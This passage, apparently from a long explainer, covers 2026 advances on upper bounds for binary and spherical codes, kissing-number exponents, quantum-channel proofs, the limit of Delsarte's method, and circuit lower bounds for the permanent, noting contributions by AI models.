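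With a = 1/2, that limit is 1 − 2b, which exceeds 1 − 2δ whenever b is less than δ. If the guess had been right, letting b approach δ would have given an upper bound of 1 − H(δ) on the rate. This equals the Gilbert–Varshamov lower bound, so the guess would have determined R₂(δ) at every distance. Barg suggests that narrowing the difference between the two eigenvalues could lead to further progress.

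### Why the proof also needs layers of constant weight

The whole-cube bound κ_H is tighter than the first MRRW bound everywhere, but not always tighter than the second. At δ = 0.1, κ_H is 0.6998 and the second MRRW bound is 0.6927.

The formula for κ_H includes two older bounds as special cases. Setting b = 0 gives the first MRRW bound, and setting a = 1/2 gives the Bassalygo–Elias bound. Barg notes that nobody had previously obtained both from a single construction in Delsarte's method. For δ up to about 0.074, the best choice is a = 1/2, so κ_H is no better there than the Bassalygo–Elias bound. The second MRRW bound is not a special case of the formula. Its 1977 proof first restricted the code to words of one weight, and the new proof has to do the same.

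Suppose that all codewords have weight αn. Returning to general codes at the end adds 1 − H(α) to the bound on the rate, as in the Bassalygo–Elias inequality. Each codeword now divides the positions into αn places with a 1 and (1 − α)n places with a 0. The proof builds one harmonic space on the places with a 1, with k = βn, and another on the places with a 0, with k = γn. It attaches the product of the two spaces to the codeword. If the highest level is un, the bound on the rate is

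1 − H(α) + H(u) − αH(β/α) − (1 − α)H(γ/(1 − α)).

H(u) is the exponent of the dimension of the surrounding space, and the last two terms are the reductions due to the two harmonic spaces. κ_CW(δ) is the lowest value that this expression can approach, subject to a condition on the largest eigenvalue of another tridiagonal matrix.

With β = γ = 0, the savings vanish and the condition becomes

(α(1 − α) − u(1 − u)) / (1 + 2√(u(1 − u))) < δ/2.

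The best choice of α and u then gives the second MRRW bound. At δ = 0.1, for example, α = 0.0636 and u = 0.0036 make the left side 0.04998, just below 0.05. The restriction contributes 0.6584 and H(u) contributes 0.0344, for a total of 0.6928. The best α and u give 0.6927.

Now let β and γ both equal a small number ε. Restoring the eigenvalue condition requires increasing u by an amount proportional to ε, which raises the bound in the same proportion. The two harmonic spaces together lower the bound by about 2ε log₂(1/ε), which outweighs the increase when ε is small enough. This is the same trade-off as on the whole cube, but it starts from the second MRRW bound.

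The argument for layers requires the best α in the 1977 bound to be strictly below 1/2. This is always the case where the second MRRW bound is lower than the first, and κ_CW gives the improvement there. At larger distances the two MRRW bounds are equal and the best α reaches 1/2, so the argument does not apply, but κ_H is already below the first MRRW bound. The two cases cover every δ, so the theorem takes the smaller of κ_H and κ_CW.

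### How far the bound moved

A table in Barg's note compares κ_H with the better of the first MRRW bound and the Bassalygo–Elias bound. This makes the improvement look larger than it is, because the best previous bound was the second MRRW bound. Gay and colleagues computed the second MRRW bound and the smaller of κ_H and κ_CW for 14 distances. The table below combines both sets of figures for the eight distances that Barg lists.

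| δ | Better of first MRRW and Bassalygo–Elias | κ_H | Second MRRW | Smaller of κ_H and κ_CW | Gain over second MRRW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.70188 | 0.69983 | 0.69274 | 0.69256 | 0.00018 |
| 0.15 | 0.59186 | 0.57792 | 0.57345 | 0.57279 | 0.00066 |
| 0.20 | 0.46900 | 0.46090 | 0.46136 | 0.45968 | 0.00168 |
| 0.25 | 0.35458 | 0.35038 | 0.35371 | 0.35038 | 0.00333 |
| 0.30 | 0.25022 | 0.24838 | 0.25022 | 0.24838 | 0.00185 |
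| 0.35 | 0.15813 | 0.15751 | 0.15813 | 0.15751 | 0.00063 |
| 0.40 | 0.08147 | 0.08134 | 0.08147 | 0.08134 | 0.00013 |
| 0.45 | 0.02527 | 0.02526 | 0.02527 | 0.02526 | 0.00001 |

The improvement comes from κ_CW at the listed distances up to 0.20 and from κ_H at those from 0.25 onwards. At δ = 0.15, κ_CW improves on the second MRRW bound by 0.0007. κ_H is 0.014 lower than the older bounds in Barg's table at that distance, the largest difference there, but it is higher than the second MRRW bound.

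The gain is small everywhere. The largest among the 14 distances is 0.0033, at δ = 0.25. The gap between the second MRRW bound and the Gilbert–Varshamov lower bound is 0.165 at that distance, so the new theorem closes about 2% of it. At δ = 0.1, the theorem closes about 0.1% of the gap.

In its announcement, OpenAI calls the new bounds "exponentially improved", which is correct in the technical sense because the exponent is smaller. At δ = 0.25, the difference in exponents corresponds to a factor of about 10 for codes of length 1,000 and about 10 billion for codes of length 10,000. At δ = 0.1 and length 1,000, the factor is only 1.13. These figures leave out factors that grow more slowly than exponentially, which can matter more than the new exponent at such lengths.

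The gain is small partly because Delsarte's method could not have improved the earlier bound by much. Salmon (2026), in *The half-rate linear programming bound for binary codes is ½ − 1/π*, proved that at δ = 1/2 − 1/π (about 0.182), the best bound the method can give on the rate is exactly 0.5. The second MRRW bound there is 0.5018 and the August bound is 0.5006, so the August theorem achieved about two thirds of the improvement possible with this method. The Gilbert–Varshamov lower bound at the same distance is 0.316, and proving an upper bound below 0.5 will require constraints beyond Delsarte's.

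## Spherical codes and kissing numbers

The same chapter improves the upper bound on the size of spherical codes. A spherical code is a set of points on the unit sphere in n-dimensional space with at least a given angle between any two of them. The inner product of two unit vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, so a minimum angle means a maximum inner product, s. A(n, s) is the largest number of points such a code can have.

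The case s = 1/2, an angle of 60°, is the kissing problem, which asks how many equal balls can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. Two outer balls overlap exactly when their directions from the centre differ by less than 60°, so the kissing number in dimension n is A(n, 1/2). In the plane, it is 6. For three dimensions, *Improved lower bounds for the kissing number in dimensions 49 to 61* (2026) recounts that David Gregory put the question to Isaac Newton in 1694. Newton held that the answer was 12, and Gregory suspected 13. Twelve balls leave visible gaps, and Schütte and van der Waerden proved Newton right only in 1953.

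Above three dimensions, mathematicians know the exact value only in dimensions 4 (24 balls), 8 (240) and 24 (196,560). Levenshtein, and independently Odlyzko and Sloane, settled dimensions 8 and 24 in 1979 with Delsarte's method. On the sphere, the variable of the polynomial F is the inner product t, and the cap is F(1)/f₀, where f₀ is the average of F over the sphere. In dimension 8 the polynomial is

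F(t) = (t + 1)(t + 1/2)² t² (t − 1/2).

F is never positive between −1 and 1/2, as the method requires, and F(1) = 9/4. On the sphere in eight dimensions, t², t⁴ and t⁶ average 1/8, 3/80 and 1/64, and odd powers average zero. Multiplying out F and averaging gives f₀ = 3/320, so the bound F(1)/f₀ is exactly 240. The roots −1, −1/2, 0 and 1/2 are the inner products between different balls in the best arrangement, so no pair loosens the bound.

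### The bound of 1978

In most dimensions no polynomial fits this well, and the general question is how fast A(n, s) grows with n. If A(n, s) grows like 2^(cn), c is its exponent. Comparing areas gives a simple bound for kissing numbers. Caps of angular radius 30° around the points cannot overlap, and each covers about (1/2)ⁿ of the sphere's area, so the exponent is at most 1.

Kabatianskii and Levenshtein found a much better bound in 1978. It uses the entropy-like function

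H_sph(u) = (1 + u) log₂(1 + u) − u log₂ u,

which plays the part that binary entropy plays for codes. Their direct bound on the exponent is H_sph(a₀), where a₀ = (1/√(1 − s²) − 1)/2. For kissing numbers, a₀ is 0.0774 and the exponent is 0.4014.

One can strengthen this bound by first restricting the code to a spherical cap. Choose a pole and keep only the code points at an angle close to φ from it. These directions make up about (sin φ)ⁿ of the sphere, so for some choice of pole at least that share of the code remains. We can then drop the component along the pole and rescale, which turns the remaining points into a code on a sphere of one dimension less. If two of the original points had inner product at most s, the new ones have inner product at most t, where

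1 − t = (1 − s)/sin² φ.

The new points are further apart, so a stronger bound applies to them. Accounting for the part of the code left behind adds ½ log₂((1 − t)/(1 − s)) to the exponent. For kissing numbers the best choice is t ≈ 0.454, with φ about 73°. The direct bound is then about 0.3375 and the added term about 0.0635, which gives an exponent of 0.400944.

This reduction is the spherical counterpart of restricting binary codes to strings of one weight. It helps only when s is above about 0.454, which corresponds to angles below about 63°, and within that range it can matter more than it does for kissing numbers. At s = 0.9, for example, the direct exponent is 1.592 and the cap-optimised one is 1.562. A new exponent of 1.58 would therefore improve on the direct bound but still be weaker than what Kabatianskii and Levenshtein had in 1978. According to OpenAI, some earlier papers improved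 on the direct bound at certain angles, but they improved on the cap-optimised bound only by constant factors. The new theorem lowers the cap-optimised exponent for every s strictly between 0 and 1.

### Harmonics on the perpendicular directions

The proof for the sphere uses spherical harmonics in place of the Fourier levels of the binary proof. A spherical harmonic of degree i is a polynomial, restricted to the sphere, whose terms all have degree i and whose second derivatives in the coordinate directions add up to zero. The classical proof attaches to each code point one harmonic of each degree, the one whose value depends only on the angle from that point, whereas the new proof attaches a space of harmonics to each point.

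In three dimensions, with the code point at the north pole, let z be the coordinate along the axis and x and y the coordinates perpendicular to it. The classical proof uses the functions 1, z, 3z² − 1 and so on, while the simplest version of the new one starts from x and y, the two harmonics of degree 1 in the perpendicular directions. Every degree from 1 upwards contains a copy of this pair: x and y in degree 1, xz and yz in degree 2, and x(5z² − 1) and y(5z² − 1) in degree 3. They count as copies because rotating the sphere about its axis mixes the two functions in the same way in each degree.

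In n dimensions, the proof can start from harmonics of any degree k in the n − 1 directions perpendicular to a code point. For n = 100, the space of these harmonics has dimension 99 when k = 1 and 4,949 when k = 2. The proof combines the copies of this space in degrees k to L into one subspace that moves with the code point. It then bounds the size of the code using the moving-subspace identity from the binary proof.

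If k is about bn and L about an, the result is the one-row bound. For all numbers 0 ≤ b < a with

2(a − b)(1 + a + b) / ((1 + 2a)√(a(1 + a))) > s,

the exponent of A(n, s) is at most H_sph(a) − H_sph(b). Setting b = 0 gives back the direct bound of 1978.

For kissing numbers, choosing a = 0.086 and b = 0.0038 makes the left side of the condition 0.5002, just above 1/2, and gives a bound of 0.43366 − 0.03604 = 0.39762. Compared with the direct bound, the larger a raises the value by 0.0322 and the attached subspaces lower it by 0.0360. The best a and b give about 0.3973, which is already below 0.400944 without using a cap.

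### The hierarchy

The one-row construction discards part of the available structure. Multiplying every harmonic of degree i by each of the n coordinates, and keeping the products separate, gives a space that splits into three parts. Under rotations, two of them behave like the harmonics of degrees i + 1 and i − 1. The third consists of tensors, which are arrays of numbers with several indices, and does not correspond to any space of functions on the sphere. Rotations still act on it, though, and when k is at least 1 it contains another copy of the attached space.

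Mathematicians call a space on which rotations act in this way a representation of the rotation group. They label the representations needed here by rows of boxes, and the harmonics of degree i have a single row of i boxes. Level 1 of the hierarchy allows a second row in the surrounding space. The chain of degrees then becomes a two-dimensional grid with more connections, which can raise the largest eigenvalue without changing the attached space. The surrounding space also grows, but with a short second row, of length about ε²n for a small ε, the eigenvalue rises by an amount of order ε while the exponent rises only by about ε² log(1/ε).

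Level r attaches a representation with r rows to each code point and uses surrounding representations with r + 1 rows. Dividing the row lengths by n gives numbers b₁, …, b_r for the attached space and a₁, …, a_(r+1) for the surrounding ones, which must alternate in size:

a₁ > b₁ > a₂ > … > b_r > a_(r+1) ≥ 0.

The condition on the eigenvalue becomes a weighted average. Each row a_i contributes 2√(a_i(1 + a_i))/(1 + 2a_i), the classical value for a single row of that length, and the weights are positive numbers that depend on all the a's and b's and add up to 1. Whenever this average is greater than s,

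A(n, s) ≤ 2^((H_sph(a₁) + … + H_sph(a_(r+1)) − H_sph(b₁) − … − H_sph(b_r) + o(1))n).

Level 0 has no attached row, and its inequality is the direct bound of 1978. Setting a₂ = 0 at level 1 gives the one-row bound.

Every level is strictly better than the one before at every angle, with or without the cap reduction. *How the Ideas Came Together* explains why proving this took extra work. Adding a row improves any fixed choice of row lengths, but the best bound at a given level might not come from a fixed choice, because an a and its neighbouring b can grow without limit together. In that limit, the pair has the same effect as restricting the code to a cap, so each level used on the whole sphere is at least as strong as the previous level used with a cap.

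The August manuscript does not give such a hierarchy for binary codes. On the sphere, each surrounding representation contains the attached one at most once, so the connections between representations are ordinary numbers. For the binary cube, some representations contain the attached one twice, so the connections would be matrices. Barg adds that the resulting bound would still depend only on distances between pairs of points.

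### The kissing-number exponent

At level 2, the exponent in the upper bound on the kissing number falls from 0.400944 to 0.39661, so the bound grows by a factor of 1.3164 per dimension instead of 1.3204. Ignoring subexponential factors, the old bound is only 1.35 times the new one in dimension 100 and about 20 times the new one in dimension 1,000.

Because of those slower-growing factors, the formula can't be used in any particular dimension. In dimension 24, for example, it gives 2^(0.39661 × 24), or about 730, but the kissing number is 196,560.

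Laarhoven (2026), in *A Note on Sphere Packing Bounds for Tuple Lattice Sieving*, computed explicit parameters for level 2 and obtained an exponent of 0.396602. The exponent matters for lattice sieving because some algorithms that search for short lattice vectors keep a long list of vectors, and kissing-number bounds limit the length of that list. Salmon (2026), in *The Rate of the Delsarte Bound for Binary Codes and Spheres*, determined the best exponent that Delsarte's method can give at any given angle. For kissing numbers it is 0.396601, so level 2 comes within about a millionth of the limit.

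| Bound on the kissing number | Exponent | Growth factor per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Upper, non-overlapping caps | 1 | 2 |
| Upper, 1978, whole sphere | 0.4014 | 1.3208 |
| Upper, 1978, with cap reduction | 0.4009 | 1.3204 |
| Upper, new one-row bound, whole sphere | 0.3973 | 1.3170 |
| Upper, new level 1 | 0.39663 | 1.3164 |
| Upper, new level 2 | 0.39661 | 1.3164 |
| Limit of Delsarte's method | 0.39660 | 1.3164 |
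| Lower | 0.2075 | 1.1547 |

### Small angles and sphere packing

Bounds for spherical codes also limit how densely equal balls can fill n-dimensional space, because one can lift the ball centres in a small region onto a hemisphere in n + 1 dimensions. The greatest possible density is at most ((1 − s)/2)^(n/2) × A(n + 1, s) for every s. The 1978 bound, with the best choice of s, gives a density of at most about 2^(−0.5991n). The new bounds approach 2^(−0.6044n) as the level of the hierarchy rises and the angle shrinks towards zero, and the exact constant in the exponent is ½ log₂(2π/e). The same constant follows from a separate argument in Euclidean space in the manuscript's first chapter.

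### What remains between the bounds

The lower bound on kissing numbers comes from a greedy argument like Gilbert's for binary codes. If no further point fits, caps of angular radius 60° around the chosen points cover the whole sphere. Each cap covers a fraction of about (√3/2)ⁿ of the sphere, so there are at least about (2/√3)ⁿ ≈ 2^(0.2075n) points. Chabauty, Shannon and Wyner found this bound independently. Jenssen, Joos and Perkins (2018) raised it by a factor of order n in *On kissing numbers and spherical codes in high dimensions*, and Fernández, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2021) gained a further constant factor in *New lower bounds on kissing numbers and spherical codes in high dimensions*, but neither improvement changes the exponent of 0.2075.

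In August 2026, the new theorem narrowed the gap between the exponents from 0.193 to 0.189, or by about 2%. Delsarte's method can yield almost no further improvement at this angle, so a substantially better upper bound will need a different kind of constraint. Salmon reports that Kominers used the functions from the manuscript's sphere-packing chapter to lower the upper bound's exponent to 0.3956 for lattice packings, in which every ball has the same surroundings. This is lower than any exponent Delsarte's method can prove for kissing numbers in general.

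The gap for sphere packing is wider. Minkowski's lower bound on the greatest density is about 2^(−n), and later work has improved it only by subexponential factors. Torquato and Stillinger conjectured that packings of density about 2^(−0.7787n) exist. Vanoni, Guo and Torquato (2026), in *Analysis of Conjectural Improvements to Minkowski's Lower Bound on the Sphere Packing Density*, derived the same rate by another method, but no one has proved that such packings exist. Even these packings would be exponentially less dense than the new upper bound allows.

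## A second proof and stronger code bounds

Later in August 2026, Alrabiah and Guruswami, computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, published another proof that the 1977 bounds on binary codes can be improved. They treat a codeword as a message sent through a noisy channel, rather than using Delsarte's method. A code with a large minimum distance withstands many kinds of noise, but no code can reliably carry more information than the channel's capacity. Each suitable channel therefore gives an upper bound on the code's rate, and finding a better bound means designing a better channel.

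### From decoding to a bound on the rate

Suppose the sender picks a codeword at random and the channel distorts each bit independently. The receiver computes each codeword's probability given what arrived, then draws a codeword with those probabilities. This rule, called posterior sampling, errs at most twice as often as choosing the most probable codeword. Its advantage is that each bit of the sampled codeword is itself a posterior sample of that bit.

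For example, take the code 000, 110, 101 and a channel that flips each bit with probability 3/7, and suppose 000 arrives. The most probable codeword is 000, with probability 8/17. But the other two codewords both start with 1, so the first bit is 1 with probability 9/17. Choosing the most probable codeword therefore gives 0, the less probable first bit, while posterior sampling gives 1 with probability 9/17.

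Let p_e be the probability that posterior sampling gets a single random bit wrong when the receiver sees only the channel's output for that bit. In a codeword, the outputs for the other bits can only lower this probability, so the sampled codeword differs from the one sent in at most p_e·n places on average. A wrong codeword differs in at least δn places, so the receiver chooses a wrong one with probability at most p_e/δ. If p_e is 0.2 and δ is 0.25, the receiver finds the right codeword at least 20% of the time, however long the code is.

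If a code's rate is above the channel's capacity, the chance of decoding correctly shrinks to zero as the code gets longer, by an established theorem. So the capacity is an upper bound on R₂(δ) whenever p_e is less than δ. Alrabiah and Guruswami call this the pretty good criterion.

Two classical channels give two of the older bounds:

- If the channel erases each bit with probability p, the receiver guesses the missing bits, so p_e = p/2. The capacity is 1 − p. Letting p approach 2δ gives Plotkin's bound, 1 − 2δ.
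- If the channel flips each bit with probability p, then p_e = 2p(1 − p) and the capacity is 1 − H(p). Letting p_e approach δ gives the Bassalygo–Elias bound.

No classical channel with two inputs gives a better bound than the second of these.

### Sending bits as quantum states

A quantum channel can give a better bound. The pure-state channel sends 0 and 1 as the qubit state vectors (√(1 − r), √r) and (√r, √(1 − r)), respectively. These vectors are not perpendicular, so no measurement can always tell them apart. The receiver applies the "pretty good measurement", the quantum version of posterior sampling, to the whole codeword. This measurement has the same bit-by-bit property. For this channel, p_e = r and the capacity is H(1/2 − √(r(1 − r))), so letting r approach δ gives the first MRRW bound.

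To improve on that bound, Alrabiah and Guruswami flip each bit with a small probability η before turning it into a quantum state. This mixed-qubit channel has a lower capacity but a higher error rate:

p_e = (1 − (1 − 2r)(1 − 2η)²)/2.

At δ = 0.25, the pure-state channel needs r = 0.25 and has capacity 0.3546. With r = 0.235, the capacity is 0.3879, but p_e is below 0.25, so the channel can add more errors. Flipping about 1.44% of the bits raises p_e to 0.25 and lowers the capacity by 0.0375, to 0.3504.

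Another channel gives a bound that improves on the second MRRW bound at every distance. The channel draws a hidden random bit that equals 1 with probability α, reveals whether the input matches it, and sends the hidden bit through a mixed-qubit channel. The bias α has the same role as the weight αn in the older proof. Gay and colleagues later proved that this bound is never lower than the smaller of κ_H and κ_CW, so OpenAI's combined bound is at least as strong.

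The channel method also gave a bound for low-density parity-check codes, a result with no counterpart in OpenAI's chapter. These are linear codes whose parity checks each involve only a few bits. If a check involves three bits, each bit equals the sum of the other two, which gives the receiver extra evidence about that bit. For codes with checks on at most three bits, Alrabiah and Guruswami used this evidence to prove a bound below the first MRRW bound at every distance. For δ from 1/6 up to 1/2, their bound is also below the previous record for these codes, by Shangguan and Yang.

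### Why the two formulas agree

The mixed-qubit bound is the minimum of H(a) − H(b) over all r from 0 to δ, where

a = 1/2 − √(r(1 − r)) and b = (1 − √(1 − 2(δ − r)(1 − 2r)))/2.

Barg showed by substitution that this is κ_H. The definitions give a(1 − a) = (1 − 2r)²/4 and b(1 − b) = (δ − r)(1 − 2r)/2. Subtracting the second from the first gives

(a − b)(1 − a − b) = (1 − 2r)(1 − 2δ)/4.

Doubling this and dividing by √(a(1 − a)) = (1 − 2r)/2 gives 1 − 2δ, so every r gives a pair a, b that meets the condition in the definition of κ_H with equality. The minimum in that definition always occurs at such a pair, so the two bounds are equal.

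Barg also found a geometric reason. For a long codeword, the channel's output lies almost entirely in a subspace of dimension about 2^(H(b)n) that depends on the codeword. The average output over all inputs lies almost entirely in a fixed space of dimension about 2^(H(a)n), made up of the Fourier levels near an. These dimensions are m and D, respectively, in OpenAI's proof, and the capacity is log(D/m)/n. Both proofs count how many of the codeword subspaces fit into the fixed space. OpenAI's count is exact at every length, while the channel proof relies on probabilities that converge only as the code length grows.

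### Priority and confidence

Alrabiah and Guruswami state that they had all their results before OpenAI's announcement, and that the announcement influenced when they published. OpenAI published first, and the claim of earlier discovery rests on the two researchers' own account. Their different method and additional result on parity-check codes make that account plausible. Barg calls the two works concurrent.

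An OpenAI model also contributed to the second proof. Alrabiah and Guruswami had worked towards a quantum proof of the first MRRW bound with help from GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. When they showed their proof to GPT-5.6 Sol Pro and asked whether the approach could match or improve the second bound, the model proposed the mixed-qubit channel. So a released model, working with two specialists, supplied a step equivalent to the one that OpenAI credits to its internal model.

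The agreement is strong evidence that κ_H is a correct bound. The proofs rest on different theorems, so a mistake in one would be unlikely to produce the other's formula. For instance, the internal model's first guess for the matrix entries would have given a different and much lower bound. In *Quantum channel bounds for constant-composition codes*, Akhiiarov, Boyvalenkov and colleagues (2026) found that suitable channels also yield OpenAI's other binary bounds. The channel proofs do not cover spherical codes, though Alrabiah and Guruswami suspect that their approach could be useful there.

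### The honeycomb bounds

Gay and colleagues improved the exponent again before the end of August. Their honeycomb framework extends the chain of Fourier levels in OpenAI's whole-cube proof, much as the hierarchy for spherical codes extends the chain of degrees. The framework's first level allows a second row in each of the two box diagrams that label a representation, which turns the chain into a three-dimensional grid.

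The first honeycomb bound, κ_HC, is the lowest value that

H(x) + (1 − x)H(u) + xH(v) − H(z)

can approach, subject to a condition on an eigenvalue. Here x and z correspond to a and b in κ_H, and u and v measure the lengths of the two new rows. Setting u = v = 0 gives κ_H. Another restriction of the parameters gives the second MRRW bound exactly, without first restricting the code to words of one weight.

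One new row is enough to see the improvement. If u = 0, the condition is

2√(x(1 − x)) × (P√(1 − v) + (1 − P)√v) > 1 − 2δ,

where P = ((1 − 2z)² − (1 − 2x + 2xv)²) / (4x(1 − x)(1 − 2v)).

For δ = 0.25 and x = 0.08, z can be at most about 0.00581 without the new row, and the bound is 0.4022 − 0.0515 = 0.3507. Setting v = 0.003 adds 0.0024 to the bound but allows z = 0.00624, so the bound becomes 0.4022 + 0.0024 − 0.0547 = 0.3499. This is below κ_H = 0.3504, and the best choice of all four parameters gives 0.3496.

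At δ = 0.1, the first honeycomb bound is 0.69274, the same as the second MRRW bound to five decimal places, but κ_CW is lower, at 0.69256. Gay and colleagues therefore take the smaller of κ_HC and κ_CW at each distance. The resulting bound improves on OpenAI's combined bound only where κ_HC is smaller.

They also used the channel method to build a series of stronger bounds. Let K and L be symmetric matrices with no negative eigenvalues, whose traces add up to 1. For each such pair, they construct a channel with

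p_e = (1 − 2 tr(√K √L))/2 and capacity S(K) + S(L) − S(K + L),

where S adds up −x log₂ x over the eigenvalues x of a matrix. With 1 × 1 matrices, K = 1 − a and L = a, so the capacity is H(a) and the result is the first MRRW bound. Matrices of size 2 × 2 give κ_HC, and numerical optimisation with 3 × 3 matrices gives lower values still.

### The limit of Delsarte's method

Barg asked how low such channel bounds could go as the quantum states grew larger. Salmon (2026) answered this at the end of September in *The Half-Rate Linear Programming Bound for Binary Codes Is 1/2 − 1/π*, which proves that the limit of Delsarte's method at δ = 1/2 − 1/π is exactly 1/2. This was the first exact value found for the limit at any distance strictly between 0 and 1/2. Salmon approached it from above using channels that send each bit as a state of N qubits and letting N grow.

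The matching lower bound limits what the method can prove and does not show that codes of rate 1/2 exist at this distance. A weaker version has a short proof. In Delsarte's method, the upper bound on the size of a code is F(0)/f₀, and we can scale F so that f₀ = 1. The average of F over the weights of all 2ⁿ strings is then 1. F can be positive only at weights below δn, and about a 2^(−(1 − H(δ))n) fraction of strings have such weights. Because the coefficients of F are non-negative, F is never larger than F(0). For the average to be 1, F(0) must therefore be at least about 2^((1 − H(δ))n), so the method cannot give a bound below the Gilbert–Varshamov bound.

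At δ = 1/2 − 1/π, this argument gives only 0.316. Salmon raised the figure to 0.5 by proving a stricter limit on how sharply a polynomial with non-negative coefficients can concentrate at low weights. According to the AI-use statement, GPT-5.6 Sol suggested the N-qubit construction, supplied proofs for the concentration theorem and drafted the paper. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 contributed to several refinements.

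Two weeks later, Salmon found the limit at every distance. The formula uses the complete elliptic integrals K(q) and E(q), which are the integrals from 0 to π/2 of 1/√(1 − q² sin² t) and √(1 − q² sin² t). For q between 0 and 1, write K′ for K(√(1 − q²)) and let

B = (ln q)/4 + (1 − q²)K K′/(2π).

Each q then gives the limit at two distances:

- At δ = 1/2 − E/π, the limit is 1/2 + B/ln 2.
- At δ = 1/2 − (E − (1 − q²)K)/(πq), the limit is 1/2 − B/ln 2.

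For example, q = 1/√2 gives K = K′ = 1.8541, E = 1.3506 and B = 0.1869. The limit is therefore 0.7697 at δ = 0.0701 and 0.2303 at δ = 0.3093. The two rates add up to 1, as the rates of a linear code and its dual do.

Salmon also answered Barg's question. As the quantum states grow, the bounds from the pretty good criterion approach the same limit, so neither method can go below it. For this paper, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, with light direction from Salmon, found a way to extend the half-rate argument to all distances. OpenAI's Codex helped prepare the draft.

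### The current record

As of December 2026, Salmon's formula is the best known general upper bound on the rate of binary codes. In November, Akhiiarov and colleagues described it as the best possible bound from Delsarte's linear program. They proved that each level of their own series of channel bounds is strictly better than the one before, so no finite level reaches the limit. They also proved that these bounds cannot be improved by a generalised form of the Elias–Bassalygo step, which gave the second MRRW bound its advantage over the first.

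A different kind of argument might give a much lower upper bound on the rate. Alrabiah and Guruswami ask whether every linear code of relative distance δ can correct nearly all random errors when the channel flips each bit with a fixed probability below δ. At δ = 0.25, existing proofs guarantee this only for flip probabilities below 0.146. If the answer is yes, the best rate of linear codes equals the Gilbert–Varshamov bound.

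| δ | Second MRRW (1977) | OpenAI's combined bound | First honeycomb level | Current record | Gilbert–Varshamov, lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.69274 | 0.69256 | 0.69274 | 0.69252 | 0.53100 |
| 1/2 − 1/π | 0.50178 | 0.50055 | 0.50035 | 0.50000 | 0.31624 |
| 0.25 | 0.35371 | 0.35038 | 0.34963 | 0.34960 | 0.18872 |
| 0.35 | 0.15813 | 0.15751 | 0.15746 | 0.15746 | 0.06593 |

At δ = 0.25, the upper bound has fallen by 0.0041 since July 2026, and OpenAI's theorem accounts for about four fifths of that. The whole reduction closes 2.5% of the gap to the lower bound.

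## The permanent and the size of arithmetic circuits

The permanent of a square matrix differs from the determinant only in its signs, yet it seems far harder to compute. The manuscript's fifth chapter gives the first circuit bound for the permanent that grows faster than the number of matrix entries.

### The permanent beside the determinant

For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a matrix with rows (a, b, c), (d, e, f) and (g, h, i), they are

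determinant = aei + bfg + cdh − ceg − bdi − afh,

permanent = aei + bfg + cdh + ceg + bdi + afh.

If the entries are the numbers 1 to 9 in order, the six products are 45, 84, 96, 105, 72 and 48. The determinant is 225 − 225 = 0 and the permanent is 450.

The permanent of an n × n matrix is the sum of n! products, one for each way of picking n entries with no two in the same row or column. When every entry is 0 or 1, the permanent counts matchings. For example, if the entry in row i and column j is 1 when worker i can do job j and 0 otherwise, the permanent is the number of ways to give every worker a different suitable job.

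The signs make the determinant easy to compute. Subtracting a multiple of one row from another leaves the determinant unchanged, so we can clear the entries below the diagonal and multiply those on it, which takes about n³ steps. The same operation can change the permanent. In the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), subtracting three times the first row from the second turns the second row into (0, −2). The determinant stays at −2, but the permanent changes from 10 to −2.

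In 1963, Ryser found a faster formula for the permanent, but computing it still takes exponentially many steps. For each nonempty set of columns, the formula sums each row's entries in those columns, multiplies the sums together, and adds or subtracts the product. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), it gives (a + b)(c + d) − ac − bd = ad + bc. For a 20 × 20 matrix, Ryser's formula has about a million products and the definition has 2.4 × 10¹⁸, while computing the determinant takes only a few thousand operations.

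### Circuits and formulas

An arithmetic circuit combines variables and constants using gates, each of which adds, subtracts or multiplies two values. Its size is the number of gates. A formula is a circuit that cannot reuse intermediate results, so it can be much larger than a general circuit that computes the same polynomial.

For example, a circuit can compute (x + y)⁴ with three gates: s = x + y, then t = s × s, then t × t. The corresponding formula is

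((x + y)(x + y)) × ((x + y)(x + y)),

which has four additions and three multiplications. Each further squaring adds one gate to the circuit but doubles the formula. For (x + y)¹⁰²⁴, the circuit has 11 gates and the formula 2,047. No formula can be much smaller, because the degree of its output never exceeds the number of variables written in it, counting repetitions.

The new theorem applies to circuits of any depth, with any complex constants and any cancellation of terms. The circuits must compute the permanent as a polynomial, so the theorem does not cover a method that gives the right value only for certain matrices.

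### Valiant's conjecture

In 1979 Leslie Valiant generalized the difference between the permanent and the determinant by defining two classes of polynomial families, VP and VNP. VP contains the families whose degree and circuit size grow at most polynomially with the number of variables, including the determinant. VNP also contains sums of exponentially many terms, provided that the terms come from substituting every combination of 0 and 1 for some of the variables in a single VP polynomial.

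The permanent is complete for VNP. *Meta-Mathematics of Algebraic Complexity* (2026) states that every polynomial family in VNP reduces to the permanent with polynomially more variables. The reduction only replaces matrix entries with variables or constants, so small circuits for the permanent would yield small circuits for everything in VNP. Valiant conjectured that VP and VNP differ, so that no polynomial-size circuits compute the permanent. Whether they differ is the algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP question. Valiant also proved that computing the permanent of a matrix of 0s and 1s is as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a 3SAT formula.

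The conjecture excludes arithmetic modulo 2 and other systems in which 1 + 1 = 0, because a minus sign changes nothing there and the permanent equals the determinant.

### The record before August 2026

A proof of Valiant's conjecture must rule out circuits whose number of gates is any fixed power of n, such as n³ or n¹⁰⁰. The proved lower bound was of order n², because the permanent depends on all n² entries of the matrix. Each gate combines two values into one, so a circuit needs at least n² − 1 gates. According to OpenAI, no higher-order bound for general circuits was known for either the permanent or the determinant, so by this measure there had been no progress on the conjecture since 1979.

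Slightly better bounds existed for other polynomials. Volker Strassen in 1973, and Walter Baur and Strassen in 1983, showed that certain polynomials of degree r in N variables need at least a constant times N log r gates. *Arithmetic circuit lower bounds from sumset expansion* (2026) calls their work a notable exception in a field where bounds without depth limits are rare. The n × n permanent has N = n² variables and degree n, so a similar bound for it would be of order n² log n. But the theorem covers sums of powers and similar polynomials, not the permanent.

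Researchers have much stronger bounds for circuits of limited depth, where depth is the number of alternating layers of additions and multiplications. Limaye, Srinivasan and Tavenas proved that some explicit polynomials have no polynomial-size circuits of constant depth. *Meta-Mathematics of Algebraic Complexity* notes that the same is true of the permanent.

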